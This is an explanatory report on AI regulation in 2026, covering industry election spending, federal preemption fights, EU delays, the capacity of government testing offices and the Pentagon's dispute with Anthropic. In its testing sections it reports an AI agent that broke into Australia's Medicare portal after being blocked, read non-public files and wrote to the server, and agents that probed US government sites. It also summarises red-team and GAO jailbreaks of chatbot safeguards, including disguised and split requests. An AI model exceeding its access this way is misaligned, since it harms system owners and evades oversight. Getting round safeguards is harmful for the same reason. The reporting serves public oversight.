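Election money also came from both sides. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if they act independently of the candidates. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*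 (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes money from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more than AI did.

The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

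Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept Bores out of Congress but did not get a friendlier nominee.

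After that both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main results were poor for nearly everyone:

| Race | AI-funded spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for | Bores lost |
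| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, then $612,000 against from a pro-regulation group | Buckhout lost the general election |
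| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Colorado was the clearest success, and it went to the side that wants more regulation. But these candidates were mostly Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of them might have lost anyway. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, and opponents of the South Carolina candidate could use the nickname "Data Center Darline".

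The committees can still claim impressive records, because they also gave to candidates who were certain to win. The crypto network Fairshake, which the AI committees copied, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The timing suggests that money explains little of the early delay in regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT, and lobbying by the AI developers jumped only when laws were already on the way. Companies seem to spend more when they expect regulation, so spending and regulation would be linked even if the spending had no effect. The better argument for money's influence is that legislators fear being targeted. A state legislator who watched a rival network spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide to write a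 weaker bill or none. This influence wouldn't appear in election results, and nobody has measured it for AI. If legislators are acting out of this fear, the losses of November 2026 should have weakened it.

### China and the hope of growth

Some governments hold back because they think regulation would help a rival. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, makes this argument about international agreements. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to bind itself by treaty. China won't accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without such checks, neither country could be sure that the other was complying. Leaders in both countries also think that the first to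 build AGI might gain an advantage the other could never match.

The United States and China might both be safer if both slowed down, but each fears slowing down alone. Other countries don't have the power to change this. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many poorer countries want access to American or Chinese technology and avoid rules that might endanger it. The United Nations works by consensus, so its agreements tend to contain only what the least willing member will accept. The EU hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, as they had copied some of its earlier rules, but few have.

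Rivalry with China is a convincing explanation for why there is no treaty. It is a weaker explanation for why the United States has no domestic law, because some safety rules would hardly slow a developer down. A company with billions in revenue can easily report a serious incident within 15 days. China itself has required security assessments and registration for many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control what they say about politics. The rivalry is a better argument against a long pause in development than against a duty to report accidents, but politicians often use it against both.

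There is clearer evidence that governments held back in the hope of growth, because they have given it as their reason. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's duties for the most general models, citing competitiveness. Both countries had young AI companies that they hoped would catch up with American ones. It is much less clear how much growth was at stake. The low estimate cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise productivity by a total of about 0.5% over ten years. A government that believed this figure would have little reason to risk much for growth, but few governments plan around the lowest estimate.

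### Washington against the states

In the United States, Congress has argued over who should regulate AI for much of the time it might have spent deciding what the rules should be. The dispute is about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and again failed to get a law.

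President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. EPIC's argument against the executive order is strong, because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The FTC's theory is harder to judge until a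 court rules on it.

Lawsuits can help weaken an AI law even before a court rules on it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mostly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed, but Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

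In Congress, the two sides have tried to trade federal rules for limits on state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

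A Senate draft would go further both in regulating AI companies and in restricting states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws.

These trades are hard to complete. Companies will accept some duties in exchange for one national rule, but safety advocates won't give up working state laws for weak federal ones. Since the election, Trahan has proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. That would please the advocates but remove most of what the companies hoped to gain, since they would still face different rules in different states. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but a bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both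 chambers.

The division of power between Washington and the states has clearly slowed federal legislation. But it let California, New York and Illinois act while Congress was deadlocked, so it may have led to more regulation so far than if only Congress could legislate.

### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

In June 2026 the EU approved a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act before they took effect. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027, and other high-risk rules to August 2028. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says the package also simplified duties for smaller organisations and added restrictions on AI that makes fake intimate images.

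The delay didn't apply to frontier developers. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The package is therefore better evidence of the political mood than of a retreat from regulating the most powerful models. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's move from "safety" towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and the desire for growth. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

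Some critics think the EU should have changed much more. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since companies will face nearly the same duties later. Such a delay can leave citizens waiting longer for protection without giving companies a simpler law.

In 2024 the UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, then won a large majority in Parliament. It had enough votes to pass almost any law and no state governments to contend with, but it postponed the bill. Wilkinson and colleagues say it concentrated instead on attracting American investment and creating a business environment closer to that of the United States. Divided authority can't explain the delay, so the UK is some of the best evidence that the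 hope of growth and dependence on American companies can be enough to delay a law.

### Do crises speed things up?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect real progress on international rules only after a crisis. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They argue that a sudden, visible disaster can overcome vetoes that hold in normal times, but that the opportunity passes as attention moves on. How governments use it depends on whether people see the event as a shared danger, whether someone has recognized authority to respond, whether institutions already exist to coordinate, and whether the main players' interests align.

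Their paper appeared in March 2026, so the following months are a fair test of it. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Legislators did not rush to regulate in response. Colorado weakened its law in May, and the EU approved its delay in June. Neither law was mainly about hacking, so this doesn't prove that legislators ignored the warning, but the warning didn't make them more cautious about AI in general. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which also appeared in June, did address catastrophic risks, though nothing shows that Mythos prompted it.

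The agent break-ins that summer had a quicker effect, probably because they had real victims. By the end of November, the EU's AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, six companies had signed the White House accord, California had sued OpenAI, and Senate negotiators had drafted a power to block unsafe models, though Congress had still not passed a law.

The EU and California could respond under existing laws, but the federal government had no such law and instead obtained a signed pledge. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' claim that crises are most effective at prompting government action where institutions already exist. It is also too early to conclude that the break-ins won't lead to a federal law. Governments adopted the first conventions prompted by Chernobyl within five months of the accident, but Congress took almost two years to pass its main financial reform after the bank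 Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Relying on crises to prompt regulation means that people are harmed first. Laws written in a hurry also tend to address only the last disaster. A law that responded only to the 2026 break-ins might require developers to disconnect their tests from the internet but do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance, so that they have something better to adopt when a crisis makes action possible.

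### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, has argued for more than a decade that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they cause serious harm. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, is also wary of early and sweeping rules. The first of their two main arguments is that early rules lock in mistakes, because legislators have to guess what the technology will become. For example, if the EU had passed the 2021 draft of the AI Act quickly, it would have had a complicated law that ignored the models that now matter most. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training could go wrong similarly if developers learn to build dangerous models with less of it.

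Early rules can also protect the leading companies, because large developers can afford compliance costs that new ones can't. Callander's chapter partly supports this worry, since it predicts that early leaders will lobby for standards that suit their own technology.

Second, existing law already covers many harms. Fraud and breaking into computers are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. A person hurt by a careless company can sue it. The class action against OpenAI over its agents' hacking relies on an anti-hacking law that California passed long before such agents existed. Judges can apply old principles to new facts one case at a time, and a bad ruling does less damage than a bad statute that covers a whole industry.

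Waiting can be rational even for a government that takes the dangers seriously. Suppose a strict rule is worth 10 points to society if it turns out to be well designed and −6 if it doesn't, and that officials give it a 60% chance of being good. Passing it now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

If governments wait until they know whether a rule is good, they will pass it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, minus the harm that unregulated AI does in the meantime. If that harm is 1 point, waiting is worth 5 points and is the better choice.

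Critics of waiting reply that officials may not get a second chance. Let q be the probability that by then the industry can block the rule. Waiting is now worth (1 − q) × 6 − 1, which is more than 3.6 only if q is below about 23%. The numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Supporters of waiting think that early mistakes are likely and damaging. Critics think that the harm in the meantime could be enormous, or that q is high and rising.

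The harm from an early mistake depends on how easily legislators can undo it. If they could repeal a bad rule quickly, so that it did 2 points of harm instead of 6, acting now would be worth 5.2 and would beat waiting even if q were zero. Recent experience suggests that AI rules are not very hard to loosen. The EU and Colorado both passed major AI laws in 2024, and by mid-2026 both had postponed or weakened them before the affected duties took effect. Companies have a strong incentive to campaign against rules that burden them, so such rules may not last long. Rules that burden large companies but keep out their competitors are more likely to persist, because the companies with the most influence may then want to keep them.

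Existing law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. This works well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for a disaster that kills thousands of people. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its managers have less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than the damage would justify.

The two sides are closer on rules that make developers disclose what they know. Such rules cost little, are easy to change and help officials learn before the industry grows. Ball himself has argued for more transparency from frontier developers. It is harder to decide whether a government should be able to stop a release, as the Senate draft would allow. A mistaken refusal could keep a useful model from millions of people, but a court can't undo the release of a dangerous one once people have copied it.

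## Do governments have the people, money and information to oversee frontier AI?

Officials with the power to stop a dangerous release must also be able to recognise one. In the United States, the UK and the EU, that job falls to small offices, none more than about three years old. The UK has the AI Security Institute. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission and is the only one of the three that enforces a law.

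### Small budgets and short careers

The US centre gets about $10 million a year. Congress allowed it up to that amount in the 2024 budget, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the same figure. The UK institute gets about eight times as much, although Britain has far fewer AI companies to watch. The institute employed more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The Commission said that year that its AI Office had more than 125 people, but many of them promote AI research or work on other parts of the AI Act. The office also offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as AI helping people develop biological weapons.

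In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, compares the US testing centre with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She reports that the FDA spends $2.1 billion a year on overseeing drugs, which is 210 times the centre's budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and the factories that make them, while only a handful of American companies train frontier models. But drugmakers pay for their own clinical trials, and they can't sell a new drug until the FDA's reviewers accept the results. The centre has to design and run its own tests, and its $10 million has to cover them.

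The developers' budgets are larger still. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power alone in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI spent an amount equal to the centre's annual budget every twelve and a half hours. Frontier developers' spending has grown a lot since then.

The gap in pay is just as wide. Ordinary US federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, and in 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing would leave hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each, which is enough to fund the US centre for ten years. Some experts will take the pay cut because they think the work matters, but they can easily change their minds when an office becomes unstable.

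The US centre has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

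Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The centre has little protection against a hostile or a friendly president because no statute establishes it. In June a House panel advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

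### Why more money may not buy expertise

In 2017 the Pentagon's digital team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged Cable to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected the application after failing to match the programming tools it listed to the job description, which asked for "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques". When the team asked for a second look, the personnel office advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. Cable got the job only after senior officials intervened several times.

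Pahlka uses this story to explain how good rules turn into bad practice. Congress wanted agencies to hire on merit, not as a favour to friends. Personnel offices concluded that the safest way to avoid bias was to keep experts out of the early rounds, so people who know nothing about software decide which programmers get an interview. Because these screeners don't exercise judgement, nobody can accuse them of misusing it. Applicants now need a contact inside the agency to get through, which is almost the opposite of what Congress intended.

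The same caution slows the writing of rules. Pahlka cites an estimate that a federal agency takes four years on average to consult the public and make a rule. At that pace, an agency that started a rule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would finish it in November 2026. Pahlka also describes an official who had heard that AI was risky and told health researchers that some programs sending data to the official's agency could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out most data analysis. Even if Congress gave the US centre $100 million, any engineers it hired would still need the personnel office's approval, and their findings would pass through managers who might not understand them.

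Pahlka's essay is about how governments use AI, and its examples are anecdotes, so they can't establish how much money an AI regulator would waste. Governments have also made exceptions to their usual hiring practices. The Biden administration let agencies skip some of the usual steps when hiring AI specialists, and a trial in which experts assessed the applicants led to better hires. The UK institute pays technical staff more than most civil servants and has recruited from leading AI companies. Its larger budget has probably bought more because it could hire this way.

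Loosening these procedures could add capacity but make governments harder to trust. The US hiring rules go back to an 1883 law against handing out government jobs as political rewards. Looser rules that let a president quickly fill a testing centre with the best engineers would also make it easier to fill it with loyalists.

### How a government tests a model

In the United States and the UK, the government needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, because neither country has a general law that lets officials demand access. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the US centre access to major new models before and after release.

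When a model is nearly ready, the company gives the testers an account to use it. The model usually stays on the company's computers. Testers send it questions or tasks and record its responses, but they don't receive its weights, so they can't examine it freely. The company largely decides which version they see and for how long. It may also keep training the model after the tests, in which case the public gets a slightly different version.

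The testers then do roughly three kinds of work. They ask the model questions whose answers would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and have specialists grade its responses. They connect the model to a sealed-off computer and set it tasks such as breaking into a practice network. They also try to get around its safeguards, usually by disguising a harmful request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

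A model's safeguards may block it from answering questions about weapons that it could otherwise answer. Testers who want to measure its knowledge need a version without those safeguards, which only the company can provide. If the company refuses, testers can't be sure whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge or the safeguards. A company can also withhold its training data, its own test results and the model's private reasoning.

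Finally, the testers send their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix anything and whether to release the model. Publishing the findings is also optional. The US centre stopped publishing its reports in 2026, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

Officials don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 the US centre tested such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The US government could therefore examine a Chinese company's model more freely than those of most American companies.

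The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the legal right to order a developer to open a model for evaluation, to ask for its source code and to appoint outside experts to do the work. The Commission can use this right when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. But the right may not cover models that companies use only internally. Voluntary testing also tends to miss these models, because companies mostly offer governments the models they plan to sell.

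### What small teams have found

Even with these limits, government testers have found serious flaws. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one working day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. To help find them, it used a version with those safeguards removed.

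The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the UK institute's broader results from testing more than 30 models in two years. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was getting harder. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a method that worked across a range of harmful biology questions on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Models also improved quickly at hacking, completing about a tenth of beginner-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025.

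In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking the companies for special access. These were the four most popular AI platforms that April, based on usage statistics. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It assigned the platforms to scenarios at random and identified them only by letter in its results, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

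GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* in November that all four produced a workable plan in less than 12 hours, with details such as a target, a time and a method. The platforms refused requests, removed answers or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common tricks. GAO then checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

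GAO thought the danger was that a chatbot could assemble existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure that advantage properly, researchers would have to give the same task to people with only a search engine. The test also can't establish which company's safeguards are best, because it used only one scenario per platform. But it is strong evidence that the safeguards on the most popular products could not stop a determined user in spring 2026. It also shows that a congressional auditor can produce useful findings without the consent of the companies or the White House.

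These successes are easy to misread, because finding a flaw is much cheaper than showing that there are none. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. Suppose instead that testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the testers can't reasonably rule out, which is approximately

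p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people made a million similar attempts on the released model, up to 3,000 might succeed. To lower that limit to three, the testers would need a million failed attempts of their own. Even these estimates are optimistic, because real attackers share what works and don't choose their methods at random. So although a team of 20 can expose embarrassing flaws in a large company's model, it can't certify that the model is safe.

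### What governments learned late

Testing before release would probably not have caught the agents that reached government websites in 2026, because at least some of them were internal OpenAI systems. Governments learned of the main cases from others.

| Website | Date of activity | Who found it | When the government or public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | 83 days |
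| US Education Department's civil rights data site | 17 June | Transluce, an independent research lab | Transluce told the department on 25 September | 100 days |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau data | Summer | OpenAI's internal review | OpenAI told the public on 25 September | Uncertain |

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of its messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, the agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. When the portal blocked the agent, it found a way in, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates this to 18 June, which was already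 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told no one in Australia for another 29 days, then emailed a mailbox for public reports of security flaws. The email arrived at 2:42 am and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre that day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

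OpenAI therefore had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before it told the government, and the warning then took nine more days to move up through the bureaucracy. But for most of the 83 days before the email, neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have known about the breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could in principle have spotted the intrusion in its own records. A law requiring immediate reporting would have saved about a month, but OpenAI couldn't have reported the breach before noticing it.

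Australia's acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held combined statistics and no one's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), but it had not always been open about the breach. Görgen points out that after notifying Australia, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted this one, alongside its own protocol for reporting them.

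In the United States, outsiders found some of the evidence in public archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied traffic that agents had sent through a Portuguese web archive. The first name on the report is Jack Cable, the applicant whom the Pentagon's personnel office had once sent to Best Buy. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site. One contained a crude, unsuccessful attempt to trick the database into ignoring its filters. More than 10,000 requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these matched a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states, taken from a public test of web research. Apparently nobody had told the agents to hack anything, and they were just trying to answer the question.

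Accounts differ on who discovered the SEC and Census cases. Görgen credits Transluce, but Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI found them in a review and Transluce supplied further details. The Associated Press account is probably right because it is more precise and closer to the people involved. OpenAI found no access to non-public SEC information. The length of the delay is uncertain because Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, date the activity only to the summer.

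Programs probe government websites constantly, so a failed attempt to read public statistics, like the one at the Education Department, arguably doesn't deserve an investigation. The Australian case is more worrying because the agent got in and wrote to the server, and a more harmful intruder might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

Few governments are ready to learn from such cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking that companies comply. A count of published policies can't measure how well they work, but the Australian case fits the pattern. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but the warning took nine days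 to reach it. After the breach, the government therefore ordered PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* to examine how agencies pass warnings to one another as well as what AI companies should have to report.

### Depending on the industry

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribes, because an agency that gets its staff, equipment and knowledge from companies can gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

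Aviation shows the danger of a regulator depending on the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had plenty of legal power but too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf and relied on the company to tell it what to examine. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't understand the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

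AI testers depend on developers in similar ways. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, or could soon. Their experience is valuable, but an official who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Public supercomputers, which the UK institute can use, make testers less dependent on developers for some research. They don't help with a closed model, because the company keeps the weights and the tests have to run on its machines.

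Voluntary access also puts subtler pressure on a testing office. If the office publicly says that a company's new model is too dangerous to release, the company may give it less time with the next model, or none. Companies welcome some criticism, and OpenAI willingly publicised the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because the centre had helped fix them. A finding that required a six-month delay would be much less welcome. Even without suppressing any results, the office might gradually focus on problems that are easy to fix.

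The industry's own support for stronger testers is hard to interpret. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and backing. It may want competent oversight, or it may prefer a friendly tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them. John Nay and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, both work for the AI company Norm Ai. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, they argue that agencies should hire many more technologists. They are right about the shortage, but they also expect agencies with more expertise to become more comfortable changing their rules to accommodate AI. Greater expertise can make a regulator either stricter or more lenient, depending partly on who provides it.

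There is no good evidence so far that developers have captured either institute. The UK institute has published unflattering results about the companies that give it access. The US centre has stopped publishing, and the reason could be pressure from the industry or the White House, security concerns or a shortage of staff. But secrecy makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the company did about it.

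OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July 2026 and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Görgen, one of its jobs would be to define how companies report incidents. Its members understand the technology better than almost any official, and a shared standard could be much better than an email to a public mailbox. But a government without its own investigators would have little basis to object if the standard left out cases like the Medicare breach.

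## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about state pressure on AI companies?

In 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with billions of dollars in losses over the wording of a contract, although no federal law let it fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government declared the company a risk to national security.

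### Two refusals

Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

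In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the two restrictions.

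In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from certain federal contracts on security grounds. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

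### The punishment

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump responded on social media by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

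Agencies began to comply the same day. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, the nuclear regulator banned it, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen to them if they stayed. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

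The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed the company about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the wording it first published on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. In a leaked message to staff, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's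 safeguards "safety theater". A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. One of them, a 2018 law, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to sue twice.

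| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
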